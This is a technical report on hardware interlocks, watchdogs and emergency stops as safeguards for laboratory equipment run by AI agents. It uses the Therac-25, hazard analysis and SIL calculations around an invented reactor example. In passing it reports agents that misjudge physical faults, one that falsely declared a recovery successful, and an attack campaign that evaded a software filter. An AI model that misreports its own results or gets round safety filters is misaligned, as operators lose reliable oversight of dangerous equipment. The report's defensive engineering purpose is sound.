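# Hardware Interlocks and Watchdogs as the Last Safeguard on AI-Directed Laboratory Experiments

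## What interlocks and watchdogs do in a laboratory run by AI

An interlock is a safety device that prevents a machine from running, or halts it, unless a physical condition holds, such as the lid being shut, the coolant flowing or the temperature staying below a limit. A watchdog is a timer that halts the machine if the computer controlling it stops sending signals. Interlocks, watchdogs and the emergency stop button make up the hardware stops, which are circuits or devices outside the control software that can halt equipment. None of these is new, and centrifuges, lasers and furnaces had interlocks long before language models ran them.

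King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. In a self-driving laboratory, software picks the next experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the result feeds the next choice. A newer development is the agent, an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and issues commands to instruments. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe an agent that wrote the recipes for a sputtering system, a vacuum machine that coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick. After two rounds of feedback from measurements, a mirror made from its recipes had a layer period within 0.79% of the target. The team also found sixteen failure modes in the interface between the agent and the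 machine.

Ordinary laboratory safety relies on a trained person in the room who can see the foam rising and turn off the heat. Without that person, a model's command can be well formed but physically dangerous, a problem that *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, add that remote users see only logs, dashboards and limited telemetry, so a fault that a person at the bench would have corrected can spread through a queue of experiments.

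From here on, this report uses an invented example with illustrative figures, in which an agent runs a small jacketed reactor (a vessel inside an outer shell through which fluid can flow). The reactor holds 0.5 kg of liquid with a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram and kelvin, so 1 kJ warms the liquid by 1 kelvin. It has a 500 W heater, a dosing pump that adds reagent, a stirrer, and a cooling circulator that pushes cold fluid through the jacket. It normally runs at 80 °C. With the heater full on, no cooling and no heat losses, the liquid warms by 30 kelvin per minute.

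### One command, from the agent to the heater

Suppose the agent decides to heat the reactor to 80 °C. It sends a short structured request containing the name of a heater and a number. Orchestration software checks, queues and records the request. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one example of such software. Before a command reaches hardware, the software checks that the command name exists, that no required input is missing, and that each input has the right type and a value within its allowed range.

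The next level is the driver, the code that turns "heat to 80 °C" into the bytes that one particular instrument accepts. Those bytes carry very little of what the agent meant. In Yang and colleagues' examples, the message that switches a relay is three bytes long and contains no units, limits or information about what is wired to the relay.

Inside the instrument, firmware (the program stored permanently in the device) compares a thermometer reading with the requested temperature and switches the actuator, here a relay, on and off. The relay connects the 500-watt heater to the power supply, so a command produces no heat until the relay closes.

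Real chains are more complicated, as the sputtering system of Penkov and colleagues shows. The agent sends its recipe through a bridge of 17 tools to a control application on a Windows workstation. Windows cannot keep time accurately enough for the shutter, so the workstation sends short sequences to separate motor controllers. The agent therefore writes two levels above the hardware that sets the layer thickness. A programmable logic controller, which is an industrial computer, runs the vacuum, and the workstation can read the controller's state but cannot command it.

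A software check can fail at any of these links. Range checks usually test one number at a time. In the example reactor, they accept a request to dose reagent and a request to stop the stirrer, but doing both lets unmixed reagent collect and later react all at once. Timing also causes problems. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that parallel calls from an agent can have unpredictable consequences on real instruments, and recommends guards that reject commands to a busy device.

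A command can also be lost without an error. Penkov and colleagues found that every command that changes something returns "success" as soon as the control application accepts it, whether or not it takes effect. One form of command returned no error, left no trace in any log and did nothing, so the power supply stayed off while the caller had every reason to think it was on. For a reactor, the greater danger is that a "heater off" command is lost in the same way and the heater stays on. If the connection drops halfway through a command, the caller cannot tell from the response whether the machine carried it out. In both cases, the caller needs to make a second call to read the device's state, and that reading may be out of date.

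A software stop can be slow. On the sputtering system, an abort started a full shutdown that took about 30 seconds, and a dialog box could stall it until an operator clicked. If the example reactor took as long to shut down and its heater stayed on until the last step, the liquid could warm by another 15 kelvin.

Sensor and relay failures are the worst case because software cannot work around them. Yang and colleagues point out that an incubator with a lapsed calibration may keep reporting its set temperature while the real conditions drift. Similarly, a thermometer that has slipped out of the liquid reads low, so the firmware increases the heating while every higher-level check passes. If the relay's contacts weld shut, the heater stays on, and the program can only repeat its command to open the relay.

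A hardware stop against these faults needs its own temperature sensor, its own switching circuit and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) in series with the heater's supply. The contactor is the final element, the part that physically acts. When the liquid exceeds the temperature limit, the contactor opens and cuts power to the heater, regardless of what the agent, driver, firmware and first relay are doing.

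### What triggers each kind of stop

That circuit is a limit interlock. It acts when a measured quantity, such as temperature, leaves its permitted range, or when it detects an unsafe state, such as an open door. Many centrifuges have one on the lid, which Yang and colleagues cite as an example of protection that the host computer cannot bypass, whatever script it runs. A limit interlock responds to the physical condition whatever the cause, so it covers a bad decision by the agent, a software bug or a welded relay. But it covers only what it measures, so an over-temperature interlock on the reactor won't stop a dosing pump from overfilling it.

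A watchdog acts on an absence. The controller sends a regular signal, the heartbeat, and each heartbeat restarts a timer; if the timer runs out, the watchdog triggers the stop. This catches the frozen program, the crashed computer and the cut cable. It does not catch a controller that is running normally and carrying out a terrible instruction, since the heartbeats keep arriving on time. (Which part of the software should produce the heartbeat is a design question of its own.)

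The term "heartbeat" is also used for signals that don't shut anything down when they are missed. PUDA publishes heartbeats as telemetry, and *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) lists them among the services of a program that runs alongside a chromatography instrument. People and programs can use a heartbeat on a status display to check that a device is still running. A heartbeat is part of a hardware watchdog only when a timer outside the controller can cut power or close a valve on its own if the heartbeat stops.

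An emergency stop relies on a person who sees, hears or smells trouble and presses a button wired to the final elements. Unlike a limit interlock, it can work against hazards that no designer foresaw. But someone has to be there to notice the trouble and press the button in time, and a self-driving laboratory running overnight may have nobody present. An "abort" button on a web page is not an emergency stop in this sense, because its signal travels down the same chain as every other command.

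A stop "trips" when it acts, and a spurious trip is one that occurs without real danger. A trip should bring the equipment to a safe state, in which the hazard cannot grow. This does not always require switching everything off. For example, cutting power to the cooling circulator during a reaction that gives off heat increases the danger.

### A limit in the driver and a limit in a circuit

Most of the protection designers describe for AI-directed instruments is software, and some of it is good. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a gate that rejects any experiment with a setting missing or out of range. It sets its limits at levels the equipment can sustain, below the absolute maximum. The bridge in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) starts in a dry-run mode that moves no devices, and someone has to change its configuration before it can operate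 real hardware. Penkov and colleagues put five mechanisms on the server side, including access keys with fixed permission levels and interlocks inside the control application.

These limits are ordinary deterministic code that does not depend on the model, so no wording of a request changes what they allow. This is a large improvement on writing "never exceed 100 °C" in the agent's instructions. Unlike a circuit, they can also reject a bad request before it uses any instrument time and return an error that the agent can use to correct itself.

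They are still software, however, and can fail as software does. If the workstation freezes with the heater on, the code that checks the temperature freezes too. They might also be deliberately evaded. Penkov and colleagues did not test their safety layer against attack and do not claim that it would hold. They report that another team, working with trapped ions, ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own software filter and found that one stage could be evaded.

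More mathematics does not remove the dependence. *Safe-SDL* proposes a "safety kernel" between the planning model and the hardware that uses control barrier functions. The designer chooses a function h of the state of the equipment that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The kernel then replaces the agent's command with the nearest command that keeps h from falling too fast; in the simplest version, h may fall no faster than γh, where γ is a constant. For the example reactor, let h be the distance in kelvin below a software ceiling of 100 °C. Heater power P warms the liquid at P/C, where C is 1,000 joules per kelvin, so (ignoring heat losses) the condition becomes

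P ≤ γ · C · (100 − T).

With γ at 0.01 per second and the liquid at 80 °C, the kernel allows 200 W and would reduce a 500 W request to that limit. At 95 °C it allows 50 W. The scheme works as long as T is correct and the relay switches as commanded. If the liquid is at 95 °C but a displaced thermometer reads 60 °C, the kernel allows 400 W.

A limit that would disappear if the computer were switched off is a software limit, not a hardware one, however deep in the stack it sits. Firmware limits fall in between, because they survive a crash of the agent's computer but not a fault in the instrument's own processor. Yang and colleagues observe that some instruments enforce safety themselves, that others only raise an alarm and leave the host to act on it, and that manufacturers rarely document which is which. Whoever installs the agent therefore has to check each device.

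A common instrument interface does not guarantee correct safety limits. According to *LAP* (2026), SiLA 2, the most mature open standard for connecting laboratory instruments, has no way to express a physical safety limit. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, announced in August 2026, attaches enforced limits to a driver. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a driver cannot infer the accurate limit, and calls for emergency stops independent of the model.

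### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of a manufacturer giving software the job of hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a hospital radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

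AECL had built two earlier machines with a French partner, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both could run without their computers, which only added convenience, and both kept the standard hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of these hardware protections. The machine still had an interlock system that removed power after a hardware malfunction, contrary to the popular account that it had no hardware protection. But software checks replaced many of the traditional interlocks, including those that confirmed the position of the turntable, which carried the parts that spread or filtered the beam. X-ray mode needed a beam current about a hundred times greater than electron mode because a filter in the beam path absorbed so much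 of it, and the basic hazard was running that high current without the filter in place.

On 21 March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed the settings as verified. She turned on the beam, and the machine stopped, showing "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. Such stops were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, had received roughly 16,500 to 25,000 in under a second. He died five months later. A second Tyler patient died in May after the same sequence. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, and found that a practised typist could trigger it by changing the prescription faster than the program could register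 the change.

Several protections failed together at Tyler. The dose display read low because the radiation had saturated the detectors. Leveson and Turner's drawing of a typical treatment room shows emergency switches, but no one could have reached one in time. The video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not know anything was wrong. An interlock shut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds, which was too late.

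The most telling evidence comes from a radiation therapy school in Chicago, where the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students arrived, then stayed quiet for months. He traced the trips to odd editing sequences at the console, which triggered the same bug that killed patients in Texas. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. The cases allow a rough comparison of the same bug with and without those circuits.

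The trips had occurred since the school acquired the machine, and each was a sign of a serious software fault that nobody had yet identified. When a hardware stop works, the fault that keeps triggering it can go unnoticed.

AECL eventually added a circuit that halts the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, six months before the first Tyler overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and they extended their lessons to every system in which computers control dangerous devices.

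The case gives laboratories strong evidence that the same faulty software can be harmless or lethal depending on whether an independent circuit backs it up. That circuit probably matters even more when an agent runs the equipment. The Chicago students found the bug by entering things in orders that no designer had tried, and an agent can do the same all night, faster than any typist.

The Therac-25 accidents do not show how often software limits fail in a chemistry or physics laboratory, because there were only eleven machines, all of one design, and a single programmer wrote their software with little documentation. The accidents also had causes other than missing hardware. AECL told one hospital that an overdose was impossible and told another that it knew of no other accidents. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of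 10⁻¹¹. The time scale also differs, since the example reactor takes tens of seconds to overheat, which gives a software check or a person time to act first.

The case is also a poor reason to trust a circuit just because it is hardware. Leveson and Turner write that coding errors like this one are unusual, and that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as a condition nobody listed or a state nobody considered. A limit interlock with its sensor in the wrong place has the same kind of flaw. In a thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that designers of safety-critical systems still often replaced hardware backups with software, and that software often controlled the backups that remained.

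## Deciding which hazards need a hardware stop, and how reliable it must be

A hardware stop costs money, needs regular testing and sometimes ruins an experiment with a spurious trip, so few laboratories would want one for every hazard. To decide which hazards need one, a laboratory can list the energy and material that each instrument can release, then work out what harm any sequence of permitted commands could do with them. It then counts the protections that would still work if the agent and all its software were wrong. If there are too few for the severity of the harm, the hazard needs a hardware stop, and a short calculation gives how reliable the stop must be.

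### Listing what the equipment can release

The list of hazards starts from the equipment because an agent may choose an experiment that nobody planned. *Safe-SDL* sorts hazards by field: heat, toxicity and reactivity in chemistry; biosafety in biology; and extreme conditions and radiation in materials science and physics. *PREVENT* (2025), which covers mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, adds some that are easy to miss, such as broken glass, contaminated gloves in the robot's path, and the robot's lithium-ion battery, which can explode in a fire.

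Suppose the liquid in the example reactor is a flammable solvent that boils at 110 °C. With the heater fully on and no cooling, it goes from 80 °C to boiling in one minute. That minute is the process safety time, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. It is too short for any protection that relies on someone walking over from an office.

Suppose also that the reagent bottle holds enough to release 60 kJ when it reacts. If it all reacted at once, the heat could warm the liquid by 60 kelvin, well past boiling, even with the heater off. The figure to list is for the whole bottle, even if the recipe calls for a tenth of it, because the pump can deliver all of it.

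### Asking what permitted commands could do

The next step sets aside what the agent is supposed to do and looks at what it is able to do. Leveson, co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, developed a method that suits this, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, STPA assumes that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that are each working correctly. The analyst takes each command in turn and asks what happens if the controller gives it when it shouldn't, leaves it out when it is needed, or gives it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. For the reactor, the answers might look like this:

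| Command | Given when it should not be | Left out when needed | Wrong time or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Vessel is nearly empty and overheats | Reaction stalls and unreacted reagent collects | Heater stays on and the solvent boils |
| Dose reagent | Stirrer is off, so reagent collects unmixed | Experiment fails harmlessly | Pump empties the whole bottle |
| Stir | Unmixed reagent has collected and now reacts at once | Reagent collects unmixed | Stirrer stops before dosing ends |
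| Circulate coolant | Liquid is too cold to react, so reagent collects | Heat of reaction stays in the vessel | Cooling stops while the reaction is still giving off heat |

Stirring and cooling sound like the safe commands, yet each can set up a runaway reaction.

Limits inside a single device do not help much here. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a robot arm's firmware may refuse coordinates that would drive it into the ground, but may not prevent a collision with another arm. The same number can also mean different things on different devices. Yang and colleagues note that some centrifuges set speed in revolutions per minute and others in multiples of gravity. On a rotor with a 10 cm radius, 3,000 rpm produces about 1,000 g, while reaching 3,000 g takes about 5,200 rpm, at which the rotor stores three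 times the energy. A range check could accept "3,000" on either machine.

Nobody can list every sequence of commands, but many dangerous ones pass through the same physical condition. The solvent's temperature must pass through the range just below 110 °C before it boils, whatever combination of heating, dosing and lost cooling causes the rise. The analyst can therefore work backwards from each release on the list to the measurable condition that comes before it, which is a candidate for a limit interlock. Some harms, such as a toxic product made entirely within the permitted limits, have no such condition and need other safeguards.

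### Counting the protections that survive

The third step is to cross off every safeguard that depends on the agent or its software. For the reactor, that removes the agent's instructions, the range checks, the driver limits and the "abort" button on a web page. It also removes the thermostat in the heater's firmware when the fault is a displaced thermometer or a welded relay. Only safeguards that need no computer remain, such as a closed, ventilated enclosure that can contain a small fire.

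Changing the equipment may be better than adding a stop. A 100 W heater would take five minutes to bring the solvent from 80 °C to boiling, and a reagent bottle a quarter of the size would hold only enough reagent to warm the liquid by 15 kelvin. These limits don't need testing, and no command can remove them.

*Safe-SDL* is more generous in what it counts as an independent layer. Its design checks the agent's plan in the orchestration software, then applies barrier functions on dedicated hardware with verified firmware. It concludes that no single failure can cause harm without getting through several independent layers. That is reasonable if the failure is a dangerous plan, but not if it is a faulty thermometer whose reading both layers use. *Safe-SDL* itself lists among its risks sensor failures that give the system a false picture of the laboratory. Independent layers therefore have to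 be counted separately for each fault, because a layer that works against one may be useless against another.

### How agents and automation code go wrong at the bench

It is reasonable to assume that all the software is wrong at once. The reported errors show that this can easily happen, because the agent and the software checks often rely on the same mistaken belief about the equipment.

A dosing device in a University of British Columbia laboratory has a software-controlled glass door. According to Wattoo and colleagues, the door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. A person made this mistake, but agents write similar scripts. The team then asked a collaborator to plant the kind of bugs a naive programmer might write in scripts for a test bench. Changing one or two lines made two arms collide, and lowering one coordinate from 0.10 to 0.08 drove a vial into the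 ground and broke it. RABIT, the team's checking software, caught every door error but missed the collision. The arms had no common coordinate system, and converting between their two systems gave an average error of 3 cm.

Agents also misdiagnose faults. When Anthropic announced its Model Hardware Standard, it reported that researchers at Genentech were using Claude, Anthropic's model, with protein samples when some samples foamed and caused errors. The researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that these were physical failures, not software bugs. Anthropic mentioned no damage and did not say how often this happened. Still, a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy, since changing the code does not remove foam.

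A scanning tunnelling microscope images atoms with a very sharp metal tip held just above a surface. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents restore damaged tips on a real instrument. Two runs succeeded with no human help after the opening prompt. In one of them, the agent detected a protrusion rising towards the tip and withdrew the tip in time.

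In another run, the motor that moves the tip over longer distances jammed, and nobody told the agent. It noticed something was odd, guessed that the tip had travelled off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and commanded longer moves. It later realised that the number of steps it had commanded did not show how far the tip had gone, but it never identified the jam. After the operator explained the problem and raised the motor's voltage, the agent commanded another 6,000 steps, and the tip moved about 6.5 nanometres.

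An agent that raises its settings when it sees no effect would be dangerous on the example reactor, because a displaced thermometer could lead it to keep requesting more heat.

Cheng and colleagues also saw an error of duration, one of the types that STPA covers. An agent in training used a gradual ramp to set the strength of a shaking motion, which made each shake last far longer than the agent had planned. Not all the failures were the agent's fault. When the team secretly fitted a bent tip, the agent did not identify the cause, but a human expert who took over could not get a good image either.

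Newer models still make mistakes of this kind in simulation. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on tasks that included a simulated biology laboratory and building with LEGO bricks. The models used two robot arms in 15 cases and failed in 7. Both of GPT-6's failures involved the arms getting in each other's way, while Opus 5's five came from poor coordination or doing things in the wrong order. In one building task, the supporting bricks had shifted by about 70 mm, but Opus 5 declared the recovery successful and planned to place the next brick at the old position. These results are more anecdotes than statistics, because the numbers are tiny and the published outcomes of the brick test do not add up to its ten cases for either model.

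### Benchmark scores and accident rates

Benchmarks use far more cases, though they mostly test answers to questions. The best known is *LabSafety Bench*, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), which has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. Of 19 models, GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at about 87%. The top score for identifying the hazards in a scenario was only 67.85%, by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, partly because it wrote longer lists. When the team fixed the number of hazards each model could name, GPT-4o scored higher. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

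*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 tasks photographed through a laboratory robot's cameras. The models had to spot the unsafe factors, explain the danger and plan a safe response, which could be to stop or refuse. GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score of the models, at 53.7 out of 100, while trained people scored 87.3. It also underestimated the danger in 33% of the moderate- and high-risk scenes, compared with 5.5% for the people. Models that did well on the multiple-choice part did not always do well on the open questions. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both got 73.2% on the multiple-choice part, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2.

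*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores for laboratory judgement in general, including safety. Experts wrote 756 open questions from real laboratory records, asking for example what a photograph of a flask shows and what to do next. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the answers, but experts who checked a sample agreed closely with their scores.

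A laboratory can use such scores to compare models and find out what they tend to miss, but not to estimate an accident rate. The PhD-level participants got fewer than half the marks on *LabOPBench*, but that doesn't mean they have accidents in half their experiments, because the questions are chosen to be difficult and most laboratory work is routine. A wrong answer may also be harmless, or be corrected after the next reading. *APEXA* (2026), which describes agents that process X-ray data, reports that none of the agent benchmarks it reviews grades a model by the physical consequences of its actions.

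A benchmark might give some idea of how often an agent misjudges dangerous situations, but not of how often those situations arise, which can change the expected number of errors a hundredfold. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 commands a year, about one every five minutes, and misjudges 30% of dangerous situations. If one command in 10,000 is sent in such a situation, the agent makes 3 dangerous errors a year. If one in a million is, it makes 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years.

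### Layer-of-protection analysis

The required reliability of a stop comes from a method that chemical plants use, called layer-of-protection analysis. It needs two ideas. A demand is an event in which a protection has to act to prevent harm, such as the solvent approaching its boiling point with the heater stuck on. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the protection does not work when a demand arrives. The accident frequency is then

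accident frequency = demand frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

with one PFD for each independent layer.

Suppose the reactor produces 0.5 demands a year, or one every two years. The laboratory decides that it can tolerate a solvent fire spreading into the room no more than 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. The enclosure fails to contain one fire in ten, so its PFD is 0.1. The hardware stop therefore needs a PFD of at most

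0.001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.02,

which means that it may fail in no more than one demand in 50. Without the enclosure, the limit is 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500.

Standards group these figures into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems.

| Level | Rare demands: PFD | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour |
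|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A required PFD of 0.02 falls in SIL 1, and 0.002 falls in SIL 2. The SIL alone is not enough for choosing which stop to buy, because a stop with a PFD of 0.05 is also SIL 1 but would allow 0.0025 fires a year, two and a half times the target.

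The same arithmetic shows when a hazard needs no hardware stop. If the agent would break a glass door twice a year and the laboratory can tolerate that, the required PFD is 1 and a software check, added to save money, is enough. A required PFD between 0.1 and 1 calls for some protection, but it need not be reliable enough to qualify for a SIL.

Two mistakes are common in this calculation. The first is multiplying the PFDs of layers that can fail together. If the agent can open the enclosure, for example, the enclosure does not count as a layer of protection against the agent's errors. The second is counting the software twice. If the estimate of 0.5 demands a year already assumes that the driver rejects most bad requests, the driver cannot also be counted as a layer.

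### The weak input

The demand rate used in this calculation is mostly guesswork, because no laboratory appears to have published a measured rate for equipment run by an agent. *LabRobFail* (2026) describes failure data from laboratory robots as scarce, and its own set of more than 20,000 robot runs comes from a simulator that injects failures. Such data can help train a system to recognise failures, but they can't be used to estimate a demand rate because the designers chose how often the failures occur.

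Demand rates from human operation are probably too low for an agent. Suppose the 0.5 demands a year came from staff who used the reactor 2,000 hours a year. An agent that runs it for 8,000 hours at the same hourly demand rate produces 2 demands a year, so the required PFD drops from 0.02 to 0.005, which is SIL 2 even with the enclosure.

The hourly rate of demands on the stop may rise as well. If yield improves with temperature, an agent told to maximise yield will spend much of its time just below the limit, where a small overshoot trips the stop. Anthropic describes Claude's work with hardware as exploratory: it makes an adjustment, looks at the result and repeats. Automatic recovery can also turn one fault into several demands. *La Agente Óptima* describes a laboratory whose software restarts after unexpected faults, within set budgets, because most such faults are temporary. A displaced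 thermometer stays displaced, so each restart could overheat the vessel again.

On the other hand, agents don't get tired, and when *LabRobFail* used a model to supervise robots in real time, task success rose by 4 to 16 percentage points. Nobody knows the net effect.

A laboratory can measure its own demand rate by logging every trip with its cause, but this takes a long time. If demands arrive at random and none occurs in T years, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T a year. One year without a demand on one reactor therefore gives an upper limit of about 3 a year, and lowering that limit to 0.5 takes six reactor-years without a demand. Few agents will stay unchanged for that long, and a record from last year's agent may be a poor guide to this year's. Changing the software around the model can also change how an agent performs. In the tests by Dai and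 colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the biology laboratory tasks with one control program and 59% with another.

### Why rare and frequent demands need different measures

Standards partly address this uncertainty by treating frequent demands differently. Under IEC 61508, a stop that is needed once a year or less is in low-demand operation and is rated by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). A stop that is needed more often is in high-demand operation and is rated by the frequency of its own dangerous failures, per hour.

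A stop can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a hidden fault disables the reactor's stop once in 25 years on average, and a yearly test finds any such fault. Each fault then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the stop is out of action about 2% of the time, which gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02. If demands are rare, the test finds most of these faults before the stop is needed. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD then correctly gives how often the stop will fail when needed.

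Suppose that the agent causes 100 demands a year. Without the enclosure, the first demand after the stop breaks would start a fire, typically within a few days. If the laboratory then repairs the stop, fires can't start more often than the stop breaks, which is once in 25 years. Multiplying the number of demands by the chance that the stop is broken gives 2 fires a year, which is far too high because it ignores the repair after each fire. The yearly test hardly helps, since a demand nearly always occurs before the test can reveal the fault.

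This gives a limit that holds however often the agent causes a demand. If the enclosure contains nine fires in ten, a stop that fails dangerously once in 25 years allows at most 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 fires in the room a year. That is four times the target, although the same stop met the target exactly at 0.5 demands a year. To meet the target at any demand rate, the stop must fail dangerously no more than once in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour.

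In the table, that is SIL 1 for frequent demands. With yearly testing, the same circuit has a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2 for rare demands. A supplier's SIL rating therefore means little unless the buyer knows which column it comes from.

Designing for the worst case in this way requires an estimate of the circuit's reliability instead of a guess about the agent's behavior, and engineers are much better at estimating the former. The limit holds only if the stop measures the right quantity, acts within the one-minute process safety time, and is not worn out by frequent trips. Contactors wear as they switch, so an agent that trips the stop every day could shorten the hundred years considerably.

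## Choosing what to switch off and what to keep running

A stop must leave the equipment safe as well as work reliably. Cutting all power is the right way to stop many machines, but it has the same effect as a power cut, which can cause accidents. An explosion at a US alumina refinery in July 1999 injured 24 workers, according to the accident database of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The likely cause was an interruption in the power supply, which stopped the pumps and let pressure build up in a sealed vessel.

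The designer has to choose a safe state for each piece of equipment. The equipment must reach that state even if the power, a wire or the stop's own electronics fail.

### Fail-safe design

In a fail-safe design, equipment goes into its safe state by itself when something breaks. In the contactor in the heater's supply, for example, a spring pushes the contacts apart, and a coil holds them together only while current flows through it. The over-temperature interlock trips by interrupting that current. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut also interrupts it, so each of these turns the heater off. If the interlock instead had to send a current to trip, a broken wire could go unnoticed until the solvent overheated and the interlock failed to trip.

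Valves can use the same kind of spring, but it should close the valve on the reagent line and open the valve on a cooling-water line.

However, a spring cannot keep a pump turning for long. If the safe state requires cooling or stirring, the equipment needs stored energy, such as a battery, a raised water tank or a cylinder of compressed gas. That store may be empty when it is needed, a risk that does not arise when the safeguard is a smaller reagent bottle.

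### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power to actuators such as motors. The table below gives its definitions in plainer words, based on the quotations in *Stop Categories*, an engineering guide.

| Category | What happens | Laboratory example | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
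| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine coasts to rest | A small pump loses its supply | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | A robot arm slows down before its motors lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power and the power stays on | A robot arm pauses between samples | No |

The guide notes one exception, the Canadian standard CSA C22.2 No. 301, which permits category 2 for emergency stops. Elsewhere, the objection to category 2 is that a machine with live motors can move again.

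The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends mainly on how the machine behaves without power. If it barely coasts, category 0 is enough. Category 1 is better if the machine stops sooner under control or if a sudden stop would throw a load. Control Design, a trade magazine, gives fire as a clear case for category 0. Catalogues often use different names for these categories. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the motor-drive manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE, matches the company's STO ("safe torque off") function to category 0 and its SS1-t function to category 1. The "t" stands for time. The drive cuts the motor's power after a set delay, so a failed braking routine cannot keep the motor live.

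An emergency stop can leave some equipment running. According to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), the stop must end a machine's hazardous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks". In an example in *Stop Categories*, the emergency stop halts all motion but leaves the lubricant pump running. A reactor's emergency stop can likewise leave the coolant pump on to avoid further risks.

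The reactor's stirrer is a harder case, because it could catch someone's sleeve but stopping it could start a runaway reaction. Manufacturing AUTOMATION quotes another Canadian standard, CSA Z432-16, under which an emergency stop must "cause all moving parts to stop". The best solution is to drive the stirrer magnetically through the vessel wall, so it has no exposed shaft to catch anyone. If the shaft has to stay exposed, the emergency stop should halt the stirrer and the dosing pump together, and the reactor needs some other protection against the heat of reaction.

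### How a reactor overheats with its heater off

The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which reviewed 90 accidents, explains how an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, gets out of control. As the temperature rises, the reaction's heat output grows exponentially, but the rate of cooling grows only linearly. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, the liquid gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction further. This is called a runaway reaction, and its most common cause is cooling failure.

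The worst case is the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the liquid would warm if no heat escaped. Masaryk University's *Safety lecture* (2020) gives the formula, which for a reactor holding a mass m of liquid becomes

ΔT = Q ÷ (m · c),

where Q is the heat still to come and c is the heat capacity per kilogram.

Suppose the laboratory fits the example reactor with a larger reagent bottle for a new reaction, and the pump has added 0.5 mol of reagent that has not yet reacted. Each mole releases 150 kJ, so Q is 75 kJ. For the reactor's 0.5 kg of liquid, at 2 kJ per kilogram and kelvin,

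ΔT = 75 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 75 kelvin.

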